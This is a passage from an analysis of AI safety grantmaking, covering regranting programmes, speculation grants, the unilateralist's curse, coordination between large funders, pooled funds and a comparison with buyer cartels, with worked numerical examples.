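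Large funders miss some good projects because small grants take too much staff time. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, which is more than $15,000 an hour over 2,000 working hours. At that rate, a $7,200 grant would justify less than half an hour of work. In October 2023, a regrantor named Joel Becker gave that amount to Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness. Long had ideas for experiments but wasn't sure whether to ask for the desk and the access to AI models he needed. The grant paid for five weeks of his time, which he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

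Regranting also suits projects that are too unusual or too urgent for a funder's usual process. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000. In 2025, one of its grantmakers took a budget from Manifund, which let him make smaller grants and support work that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. In 2022, a regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund that had given the regrantor a budget approved the grant within 24 hours, before the student had to answer a law firm's job offer.

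### The Future Fund's experiment

That fund was the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed with money from his crypto exchange. FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) announced a first group of 21 regrantors in February. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for six months of grants. It paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants, and counted it in their favor if the fund itself later supported a project they had started.

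The fund also ran an open call and let its staff make grants. The Future Fund's June 2022 update allows a comparison across all the causes it supported:

| Who found the project | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26m | $377,000 |
| Fund's staff | 25 | $73m | $2.9m |

About two-thirds of the regrants were below $50,000, but they totaled only $2 million. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 made up about three-quarters of the money. Regrantors therefore found many small projects, but most of their budget went to projects large enough for an ordinary foundation to consider.

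FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports that the fund's staff resigned and wrote that they were "devastated" that it would probably be unable to honor many committed grants. According to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some grantees never received money they had been promised, and others tried to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to. More than a hundred people had been choosing projects, but their budgets all came from one man's fortune, so they all lost their funding at once.

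Manifund later wrote that the programme had distributed about $100 million. The fund's own last count, in June, was $31 million, and the final amount is uncertain.

### Manifund since 2023

Manifund started its programme in 2023 with about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor, and 14 regrantors who had between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Anyone could add to a regrantor's budget. Manifund didn't pay regrantors, partly because it suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives.

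A commenter objected that one of the 14 regrantors was the founder's partner, who was young and had little experience, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. The founder, Austin Chen, replied that she worked for Manifund, that they were now married, and that they each had $50,000 mainly to test the website as users. Donors to a regranting program rely mainly on the choice of regrantors to protect them, so favoritism in that choice does more damage than one bad grant would.

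In 2025 Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. For 2026 Manifund sought at least that much and hoped for $5 million, which would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 more people $50,000 each, with some left for top-ups. Even $5 million is only 0.5 percent of what Coefficient expects to give. By November 1, 2026, all of Manifund's programmes together had sent $7.05 million to about 167 projects that year, according to its bulletin.

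Manifund also wants newly rich employees of AI companies to fund their own regranting. Its *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that many of the best regrants pay for things like travel or an independent researcher's salary, which a donor-advised fund can't easily support unless a charity such as Manifund takes responsibility for the grant.

A single regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, runs Manifund's Falcon Fund, which launched in April 2026. Manifund describes it as an animal welfare fund with a particular interest in how advanced AI will affect animals, so most AI safety projects are outside its scope. Manifund set an initial target of $2 million. By late September the fund had given $140,000 across five grants, and it then invited proposals for another $500,000.

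### Many budgets, one gap

Suppose ten regrantors could each pay the $50,000 a project needs, and each has a 20 percent chance of finding and liking the project. A single grantmaker with the same chance would miss it 80 percent of the time. If the ten have separate networks, all of them miss it only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). But there is a 62 percent chance that two or more want to pay, and if they can't see each other's grants, the project will get the $50,000 more than once.

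If all ten regrantors have the same friends, they may all hear of the project or all miss it. The chance of missing it is then back to 80 percent, and if they do hear of it, all ten want to pay. Adding regrantors from the same circle therefore brings most of the risk of double-filling but does little to prevent missed projects.

Quick publication removes much of the risk, because regrantors can check a project's page to see what it has already raised. Four Manifund regrantors gave a combined $115,000 to Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, including $100,000 from one of them. Manifund lists $135,000 raised in total, so the other three regrantors' gifts look more like top-ups than attempts to fill the whole gap. As a different safeguard, the Future Fund was less likely to approve grants to organizations that similar donors already supported.

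Regrantors also have to be willing to share good leads, but one who wants an impressive record may prefer to be the only funder of a promising project. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes a Manifund regrantor's plan to aim for a healthy funding system instead of the best-looking personal returns, and to share information privately with other regrantors.

### An early grant as insurance

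When a project wins an award in Lightcone Commons' next shared round, the award first refills the budget of any direct grantor who already funded that project. Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000 in November, and in January the funders in the round award the same project $50,000. The first $10,000 of the award goes back to the grantor's budget, and the project receives the other $40,000. The project ends up with $50,000, the same as if the grantor had done nothing, but it gets $10,000 of that two months earlier.

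| Award in the round | Paid to the project after the round | Project's total | Returned to the grantor | Funging rate of the early grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | 0 |
| $4,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $4,000 | 0.4 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | 1 |

This is deliberate funging, and it lets the grantor act as an insurer. A researcher who has to give notice at work in November can do so knowing they will get at least $10,000. If the round's funders decline the project, the researcher keeps the money and the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to refund part of the grantor's loss when a project narrowly misses an award, and to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose early grants later look especially good.

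The rule also spreads the cost between funders. Suppose funder A gave the grantor its budget, and A and B split the $50,000 award two to one. B then supplies $3,333 of the $10,000 that goes back to the grantor, although B had no part in the original decision. This seems fair, because B has agreed to the project by then.

Evaluators have to ignore the early grant when they decide how much the project should receive. If they see that it needs $50,000 and already has $10,000, they may recommend only $40,000. The first $10,000 of that goes to the grantor, so the project ends up with $40,000, $10,000 less than it needs.

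A grantor's budget lasts longer if it goes to projects that the round will probably fund. If 80 percent of early grants are reimbursed in full and the rest not at all, $100,000 eventually pays for $500,000 in grants. At 50 percent, it pays for only $200,000. But a grant that is almost sure to be reimbursed mostly just gets money to a project sooner, while one that the round's funders refuse to cover pays for work they would not have funded. A grantor who protects the budget too carefully will neglect the unusual projects that regranting is supposed to find.

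The rule also gives grantors a reason to check with each other. If two of them each pay the same project $10,000, a $10,000 award can't refill both budgets.

Direct grants played a limited role in the first round. In later rounds, the aim is for most successful applicants to receive some of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

### Speculation grants

SFF had an earlier version of this system, and the team behind Lightcone Commons used one in its 2023 round, Lightspeed Grants. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) describes being invited to direct $200,000 of Jaan Tallinn's money as one of a group of speculators. Their combined budget was then about $4 million. About 40 people now share roughly $20 million, or around $500,000 each.

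A speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request and is expected to tell the other speculators. If a project gets $50,000 this way and the next round's evaluators recommend $120,000 in total, Tallinn pays the remaining $70,000. If they recommend $30,000, he pays nothing more, and the project keeps its $50,000. SFF doesn't carry the difference into later rounds.

SFF and Lightcone Commons differ in how they refill budgets. SFF gives the example of Alice, a speculator who has $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it:

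1. Her budget falls to $150,000.
2. In the next round, evaluators judge that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 would have done at the round's best use of money. If Alice is an evaluator herself, SFF leaves out her opinion.
3. Tallinn decides how much to put back into all the speculators' budgets together. In the example this is three times the combined value of their grants, measured in the same way.
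4. Alice's budget therefore gains 3 × $33,000, or $99,000, and rises to $249,000.

With the same multiple, a grant judged to be worth $10,000 would return only $30,000 and leave her with $180,000. She would break even if it were judged to be worth about $16,700. But the multiple depends on everyone's grants, because Tallinn's total is fixed once he has chosen it. If every speculator's grants were judged to be worth twice as much, Alice would get back the same $99,000.

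The formula rewards Alice for funding projects that the evaluators value, whether or not they needed her money. If she gives $50,000 to a famous lab that would have received the money in the round anyway, her budget can still grow. She may also fund projects that she expects the evaluators to dislike, but she will then have less to spend next time.

Speculators also decide who gets into the main round. An applicant needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed consideration, and more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Applicants can't infer their odds from that figure, because it leaves out applications that were never evaluated. An evaluator can add an application without a grant but then has to assess it, on top of the over 200 already there to read. The requirement saves evaluators time, but a project that none of the 40 speculators understands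 has little chance. Lightcone Commons dropped this requirement.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five honest, careful regrantors consider a harmful project. None of them can judge its value exactly, and their estimates are −40, −30, −20, −10 and +5. The average is −19, and four of them turn it down, but the fifth funds it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when each member of a group can act alone, because the most optimistic member then decides for everyone.

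The curse gets worse as the group grows. In the table below, each regrantor has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one and a 30 percent chance of recognizing a particular good but unusual project. The group sizes of 14 and 40 match those of Manifund's first cohort and SFF's speculators.

| Regrantors | Harmful project funded if one is enough | If two must agree | Good project funded if one is enough | If two must agree |
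|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 83% | 47% |
| 14 | 77% | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| 40 | 99% | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These figures are too pessimistic for most real programmes, since they are based on the assumption that every regrantor looks at every project and makes mistakes independently of the others. Most bad grants also do no harm beyond wasting money. The curse matters more for a project such as a set of test questions about biological weapons, which can help researchers measure what AI models know but could teach readers something dangerous if its makers were careless.

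Regrantors can try to avoid the curse by consulting each other before they pay. In the first example, the fifth regrantor would have learned that the other four considered the project harmful, and had good reason to doubt the +5 estimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer more to what the group would choose. But if regrantors defer too readily, they will stop funding projects that only one person understands. Requiring two regrantors to agree has the same drawback. With five regrantors, it cuts the chance of funding the good project from 83 to 47 percent.

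In a larger group, adding a reviewer can work better than requiring a second signature. Suppose a reviewer stops 80 percent of harmful projects and wrongly stops 10 percent of good ones. With 14 regrantors, a harmful project's chance of being funded falls from 77 to 15 percent, while a good one's falls from 99 to 89 percent. The Future Fund's staff reviewed recommendations in this way, screening mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. They rejected a few that looked harmful and admitted that their caution might also have blocked worthwhile grants. Lightcone Commons lets each funder choose whether to review direct grants personally, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out without review.

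Manifund relies on publicity as well as screening. Outsiders can read a proposal and object to it, though sometimes they have only days before a regrantor decides. Publicity doesn't suit every project, and at its launch Manifund advised people with sensitive proposals to apply elsewhere.

SFF set up a panel of nine outside organizations in 2026 to advise on grants whose benefits and harms people dispute. It asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and either give a positive or negative opinion on each or abstain. The panel cannot block grants. If each of the nine could veto a grant, the most pessimistic one would decide, and good but controversial projects would rarely get through.

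None of these checks can recover money once it has been paid out. When SFF withdrew a researcher's award in October 2026 because of his public statements, it had already paid him a speculation grant.

### Do regrantors choose better?

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible, since a new regrantor starts with the best opportunity they know of, while the professional has only marginal grants left to make. The argument is weaker if the professional's foundation would soon have funded the new regrantor's best idea anyway.

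Manifund's main evidence is Timaeus, an alignment research group. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in start-up funding in August 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient. Manifund treats the early grants like shares in a company and calculates that they are now worth $7.6 million, or 53 times their cost. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regranting in total.

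This shows that the regrantors found something early that Coefficient came to value highly. It is poor evidence of how much good they did, because a later grant reflects a funder's confidence, not results. Manifund also picked Timaeus after the fact, in a fundraising appeal, from a list of successes it had compiled with an AI model's help. A fair test would include the failures and compare all the regrants with grants that foundations made to new groups in the same year. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, discusses some regrants that were not good fits, but argues mainly that Manifund's regrantors helped Timaeus by being first, since they were not its largest funders.

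Giving first can also attract money from other funders. Manifund (2025) thinks that two regrantors' public comments probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. If so, the funging rate on their gifts was negative. Manifund acknowledges that the $335,000 regrantors gave to Apollo Research in 2023 is a less convincing success, because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

The Future Fund came closest to directly comparing regranting with other grantmaking. Its staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call. They thought the regrants were about as good as their other grants and that they would not have known about most of the projects otherwise. They would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. They expected that other funders would have paid for most of the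 best staff-led projects anyway, which suggests a lower funging rate for regrants. But these were the staff's impressions after a few months, and more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

The fund had also partly randomized who received a budget and who could only recommend grants. This could have shown whether people choose better when they control the money. The fund planned a systematic review for October 2022, but it appears not to have published any results before FTX collapsed the following month.

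## How the largest funders coordinate with one another

Most of the money in AI safety moves outside shared rounds and regranting budgets. Staff at the large funders talk privately, agree on who covers which area, publish joint calls for proposals, or pay into a common fund. Outsiders learn about these arrangements mainly from the funders themselves.

### Open Philanthropy and EA Funds

Open Philanthropy's relationship with EA Funds is the best publicly documented of the private relationships between funders, because both organizations described it when they decided to loosen it in the summer of 2023. Until then, Open Philanthropy had supplied a large part of the budgets of the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the growth of the effective altruism movement, and had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year. The two funds' chairs, Asya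 Bergal and Max Daniel, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. She regularly met Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, to get updates and advise him on daily problems and strategy.

Two funders this close will rarely pay for the same project by accident, but they may well make the same mistake. In the earlier example of copying, the first two funders both refuse a good project 9 percent of the time. If both had relied on one person's opinion, that would rise to 30 percent. Neither organization has published what Zabel and Parikh discussed, so outsiders can't tell how often their talks changed a grant.

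After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both wanted a grantmaker that was visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. They hoped that projects would rely less on a single funder, that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that EA Funds could support work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. They also wanted to limit how much each organization's actions could harm the other. Bergal and Daniel agreed to step down as chairs, and Parikh arranged to meet a different board member. The new restriction applied only to chairs, so Open Philanthropy's staff could still help choose grants at EA Funds.

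Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund, so a fund needed $1.75 million from other donors to receive the full amount. Open Philanthropy excluded anyone who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel explained that matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on existing large donors, when the aim was to make them less dependent.

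Zabel wrote that the match money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in Open Philanthropy's portfolio on long-term risks, so a donor had to consider what those grants would have achieved. If they do v times as much good per dollar as the fund, and the gift really does trigger the match, a $1 gift does as much good as 1 + 2(1 − v) dollars in the fund.

| Value of Open Philanthropy's other grants, relative to the fund (v) | What a $1 gift is worth |
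|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.80 |
| 0.5 | $2.00 |
| 0.9 | $1.20 |
| 1.2 | $0.60 |

One commenter on the announcement used the rows for 0.1 and 0.9 to show that a 2-to-1 match can be worth a great deal or very little. The last row applies to a donor who trusts Open Philanthropy's choices more than the fund's. That donor would do better to give the dollar to an equally good project without a match, where it would be worth the full $1, and let Open Philanthropy spend its $2 as it otherwise would have.

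Parikh had expected other donors to give the Long-Term Future Fund about $720,000 over the six months and the EA Infrastructure Fund about $400,000. By September 13 they had given or firmly promised around $1.1 million and $500,000 respectively, according to Linch Zhang (2023). The Long-Term Future Fund had used up its match by December 21. The EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match, and EA Funds suggested that donors who liked both funds equally give to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

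Early gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund may have attracted no extra money, because the fund reached its limit more than a month before the deadline. If so, their funging rate was 0. The rate at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which was still far from its limit, was probably close to the advertised −2.

Open Philanthropy lists two grants to EA Funds, made after May 2023, that total $5,026,513. That could cover $3.5 million for one fund, about $1.3 million for the other, and some operating costs, though the entry does not mention the match. If these grants were the match, Open Philanthropy was still paying for part of EA Funds' administration.

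One commenter suspected that the match was a generous parting grant, like the last large one Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its criminal justice work. Zabel had said that people shouldn't necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement, and that Open Philanthropy wanted to save its money for the projects it considered best. Later events give the commenter some support. The Long-Term Future Fund found enough donors to fill the match once, but its giving fell to $1.2 million in 2025 and it closed the next year. Its managers gave other reasons for closing, so the separation was at most one cause. Still, the separation did not produce a lasting independent funder of the size both sides had wanted.

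### Dividing the field

Funders can also avoid overlap by agreeing that only one of them will cover an area. Manifund reports that on September 4, 2026, Coefficient handed responsibility for funding career development and career changes to BlueDot, along with a grant to pay for it. Coefficient now sends those applicants to BlueDot, whose career grants generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000. The size and terms of Coefficient's grant to BlueDot are not public, including whether Coefficient can reject BlueDot's choices.

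The handover removes duplication between the two funders but leaves applicants with fewer chances. Suppose candidates used to apply to both funders, and each independently accepted a good candidate 60 percent of the time. Then 36 percent of good candidates would have received two offers and 16 percent none. With one funder left, 40 percent would receive none. BlueDot could offset this by accepting more people or by deciding faster than its current average of 12 days.

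Some overlap remains, but BlueDot now has to keep track of what other funders are doing for people changing careers, which used to be Coefficient's job. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organizations in AI safety and related fields, offers career grants of up to $500,000, and the Transformative AI Fund also supports individuals.

A field can also divide itself when one funder leaves. Good Ventures stopped paying for several kinds of work in 2024. The overview that an SFF evaluator published late that year listed Republican-leaning policy groups, outreach in high schools, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and the rationality community. This last is a network of writers and researchers, centered on the website LessWrong, that took up the risks of AI early. Whether others have filled these gaps depends on the area:

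- **AI sentience.** Macroscopic names AI welfare as one of its priorities within AI safety, and Longview has run a private fund for work on digital minds. Neither publishes what it spends on the subject, and Longview's fund no longer has a live web page.
- **The rationality community.** Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was among the groups that Good Ventures left. SFF's 2026 main round recommended about $3.7 million for it, of which $3.0 million came from Moskovitz.
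- **Conservative policy groups.** Coefficient still described some of them as a poor fit for Good Ventures in 2025 and offered to point other donors to them. Nobody appears to have published how much those donors gave.

These signs suggest that the gaps have partly closed, though money that arrived in 2026 came too late for any group that ran short in 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure is the strangest of the three cases, because most of its new money came from one of the two people behind Good Ventures.

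### One donor, several vehicles

Moskovitz's money reaches AI safety projects through at least three organizations.

| Route | Who can choose the grants | Moskovitz's money in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its own staff, advising Good Ventures | Most of about $1 billion, together with Tuna |
| SFF main round | Evaluators he backs, or he himself | $29 million |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Evaluators he backs, or he himself | About $5 million at launch |

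At launch, Lightcone Commons expected $10 million from him over the first year if the first round went well. His final contribution to that round is not public.

The sums in the last two rows are small compared with the first. If Coefficient's billion doesn't already include them, they raise Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the 2026 total from 54 to 56 percent. But they can matter much more to a single project. Suppose a lab with a $10 million budget refuses to take more than 40 percent of it from Coefficient. It accepts $4 million from Coefficient and another $4 million from SFF, split between Tallinn and Moskovitz in the same proportions as the whole 2026 round. Moskovitz supplies 46 percent of the SFF grant, or $1.84 million. The lab has kept to its limit on Coefficient money, but 58 percent of its budget comes from one fortune, and it would lose all of that if Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest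 in AI safety.

Matching has the same weakness. Suppose Coefficient promises a lab $1 million if it can raise $1 million elsewhere, and the lab raises it from SFF, with $600,000 from Moskovitz and $400,000 from Tallinn. The lab has met the condition, although $1.6 million of the $2 million comes from Moskovitz. If both men would otherwise have given the money to other AI safety projects, the match adds no money to the field and only shifts $2 million toward this lab.

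The exclusions in Open Philanthropy's 2023 match were a sensible answer to this problem. A rule that excludes money from anyone who already gives the field more than $20 million a year would rule out both Moskovitz and Tallinn. Tallinn's offer of $10 million to Lightcone Commons, if others gave as much, had no such published rule. Under such a rule, the $5 million from Moskovitz that was decisive at launch would not have counted toward the match.

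A lot depends on whether Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF came on top of what he would have given through Coefficient, which only he and his advisers know. If Good Ventures gave Coefficient $29 million less to spend, the money only moved from one vehicle to the other. But Coefficient says that staff time limits its giving more than money does, so without SFF, at least some of the $29 million would more likely have waited in an account than been granted.

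A donor also has good reason to use several vehicles, because each has its own evaluators, and those at one can correct mistakes made at another. SFF's evaluators evidently rated Lightcone Infrastructure more highly than Good Ventures had. Another donor who sees both Coefficient and SFF behind a project can reasonably treat them as two opinions about its quality, but would be wrong to treat them as two independent sources of money.

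### Joint calls for proposals

On June 11, 2026, five funders announced a joint call for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents, built by different organizations, interact. The five are Google DeepMind; Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org; Schmidt Sciences; the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems; and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts the total funding at up to $10 million.

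Applicants send one proposal, and Schmidt Sciences runs the process. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists two sizes of award, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, so the full $10 million would pay for ten projects at the maximum size. All the partners consider the applications, but they may not pool their money, and "the specific party or parties" that fund a project can attach their own conditions. For example, Schmidt Sciences allows no more than 10 percent for overheads.

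This should prevent double-filling within the call, since every partner sees the same applications. The partners still have to agree on who pays for a project that several of them like, and they have not published how they do this or how much each contributed. According to DeepMind's announcement, the call also serves existing programmes at Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, so some of the $10 million may be money those two would have spent on similar research anyway.

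Duplication is still possible outside the joint call. Schmidt Sciences closed its own call on trustworthy AI on May 17 and had announced no awards from it by November 1. A researcher could therefore have had a proposal pending there while submitting a similar one to the joint call, which closed on August 8. Schmidt Sciences runs both calls and could notice the overlap, but its partners would know only if Schmidt Sciences told them.

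A joint award can also make a project's funding look more secure than it is. Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts, and the later ones depend on progress. Another funder that reads about a two-year award might fund something else instead, and the project could then run out of money after the first year.

### Pooled funds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the much larger Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its early backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported on February 20 that OpenAI, Microsoft, AISTOF and others had joined, and that the total had reached £27 million.

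UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute cut more than 800 applications from 466 institutions to 101, worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. AISI funded 60 projects, at an average of about £450,000 each if the whole £27 million went to them. The other 41 applicants had spent weeks revising their proposals with specialists, so another funder could assess these with little extra work if AISI passed them on with the applicants' consent.

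The Alignment Project works partly like a joint call, though from outside it looks like a pooled fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects UK AISI funds directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project's grants in general. The backers evidently kept some control over their own shares.

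Of the £12 million that arrived after the launch, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, enough for about 12 average grants. The partners have not published a breakdown of the remaining £6.4 million. It is also unclear how much of the £27 million is new to alignment research, because Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF already funded such work and might have funded some of the same people directly. Money from a company that had never paid for outside alignment research would have added more.

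AISTOF is itself a pooled fund, so a donor's money can now pass through two pools before it reaches a researcher. This saves the donor a lot of work but makes their funging rate nearly impossible to estimate, because they would have to know how AISTOF responds to their gift and how the Alignment Project's other backers respond to AISTOF's contribution.

A shared fund removes duplicate applications and reviews while it runs, but other funders may base their own decisions on the expectation that it will continue. In February AISI announced that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It later changed its website to say that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grants. A foundation that turned down an alignment project in March, reasonably expecting that the second round would probably fund it, would have misjudged how much the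 project needed its money. Because so many backers share one fund, a single cancellation can also leave applicants without several possible sources of money at once.

### When talks break down

The most detailed complaint about coordination comes from a study by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research of funding for "meta" work between 2021 and 2023. Meta work helps other people do good, for example through training, movement building and research on priorities. About two-thirds of the money went to long-term risks, including AI. According to the study, the head of EA Funds would really coordinate the EA Infrastructure Fund's grants only with Open Philanthropy, because Open Philanthropy was reliably around. Meta Charity Funders, a newer group of donors, would have to last for some time before EA Funds considered it in its plans. The full study also quotes an expert who said a major donor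 had found EA Funds' leaders frustrating and had given up on coordinating grants for meta work.

An EA Funds employee disputed most of this. The employee said the account of the leadership's views came from notes on one informal call, without confirmation that they could be published. Nobody yet knew whether the Meta Charity Funders would hold more than one round, and it made little sense to change strategy for a single round. EA Funds had still held two calls with them and passed on applications that might interest them, and it had worked more closely with other funders. The employee could not think who the frustrated major donor might be, since EA Funds kept track of all major donors.

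Neither account is independent, since the leaders of the Meta Charity Funders commissioned the study and the reply came from the organization under criticism. Even so, both describe a fund that gave priority to the largest funder and waited to see whether the new one would survive. The employee also conceded that EA Funds had too few staff to coordinate with everyone it should, and that several of its collaborations in AI safety had started later than they could have.

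A fund with time for only one serious conversation would understandably choose Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which supplied $299 million of the $419 million in the study, or 71 percent. But if every funder does this, new funders have trouble finding out what anyone else plans, and are more likely to fill the same gaps as others or leave gaps open. The 13 funders in Manifund's table would need 78 relationships for each to talk to every other. They would need only 12 if they all talked just to Coefficient, but they would then learn about each other's plans only when Coefficient passed them on.

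Formal mechanisms can break down too. SFF's 2026 main round was its first with two funders. Manifund reports that in September Ethan Ashkie, the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, wrote that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". His organization had declined to handle some grants that evaluators recommended. It said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It also admitted that it had wrongly described its panel of outside advisers as able to approve or veto grants. Ashkie did not blame the problems on having a second funder, and outsiders cannot tell whether Moskovitz or Tallinn asked for any of these limits.

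## The comparison with cartels and antitrust law

A *cartel* is a group of businesses that agree on prices, or on whom to deal with, instead of competing. Sellers run most of the famous ones, but buyers can form them too. People who compare AI safety funders to a cartel have buyers in mind, with research groups selling their work and funders paying for it. The argument has four steps:

1. A few funders pay for most AI safety work.
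2. They share information and opinions about applicants.
3. A project that they all refuse has nowhere else to go.
4. Coordination therefore gives them a buyer's power over what grantees earn and which ideas survive.

### Concentration and shared advisers

Funding is concentrated. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the squares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. AI safety funding scored about 5,400 in 2025 and 3,300 in 2026, based on the figures in Manifund's table. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

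Coefficient's share alone accounts for almost 90 percent of the 2026 score, and the score would not change if Coefficient stopped talking to every other funder. A cartel needs more than one member, so much of the worry about a cartel is really about Coefficient's size.

Some people have roles at more than one funder, and others have moved between funders. Manifund lists JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to direct AI safety grants at Coefficient, on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Caleb Parikh runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, advises the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. Michael Belinsky, who led the Schmidt Sciences programme, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. A researcher who has fallen out with one of these people could reasonably worry about their chances with several funders.

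But people who know each other do not necessarily act together. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by an evaluator in the 2026 round, argues that SFF's evaluators can't really coordinate with other funders and pay too little attention to what Good Ventures, the largest funder, will cover. According to the critique, Good Ventures is in many cases happy for more flexible donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it avoids. If donors did this more often, those projects would have a better chance of being funded.

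### Can a shared refusal end a project?

A project that Coefficient turns down now has a better chance of finding other funding than it would have had a year ago. The other funders in Manifund's table together expect to give more in 2026 than all the funders in the table, including Coefficient, gave in 2025. Most of that money is closed to general applications, though, so a founder without contacts can't easily ask for it.

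Some funders, including SFF, also allow one enthusiastic decision-maker to secure a grant. A Long-Term Future Fund manager said in an online discussion that an application generally succeeded if any one manager was really excited about it. Such rules make it less likely that all funders will reject the same applicant, as long as the people deciding don't simply copy each other.

The danger is greatest for work that only philanthropists will pay for. An engineer who loses a safety grant can often find a job at an AI company or a university, but a group that campaigns against AI companies has far fewer alternatives.

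### Power over pay and power over ideas

Economists call a market with a single buyer a *monopsony*. Suppose funders value each AI safety researcher's work at $200,000 a year and pay every researcher the same salary. A salary of $105,000 attracts one researcher, and each additional $5,000 attracts one more.

Funders who compete for staff raise salaries to $200,000, which is exactly what each researcher's work is worth to them, and hire 20 researchers. A cartel does better for itself by paying $150,000 and hiring only ten, because it gets work worth $2 million for $1.5 million. Everyone else loses the safety work that the other ten researchers could have done.

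The cartel gains only if it has a use for the $500,000 that it values more than safety research. If funders have $1.5 million for the field and will spend all of it, they end up with ten researchers at $150,000 whether or not they compete. Foundations are closer to this case than businesses are, since they have promised to give their money away. They can still push salaries down in one area to pay for work in another, and a researcher who loses $20,000 this way is worse off even if the money goes to a good cause.

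The concern about funders' power over ideas is harder to dismiss. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, SFF tried eligibility policies in 2026 that were partly meant to keep advocacy projects from making up a large share of its grants. Another evaluator from the round endorsed the critique and said that SFF had suggested waiting to write about the evaluator's greatest concern until SFF settled its policy in September, which the evaluator agreed to do. SFF may simply have been asking the evaluator not to publicize an unfinished policy, but the delay meant that applicants heard less about the policy while the round was still undecided.

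SFF's main round had two funders, so a restriction by the organization running it could affect both men's grants at once. But a funder acting alone can also refuse to support advocacy, and a large one can do much more damage that way. Coordination makes the harm worse when it leads all the funders to adopt one funder's objection.

### A complaint from malaria research

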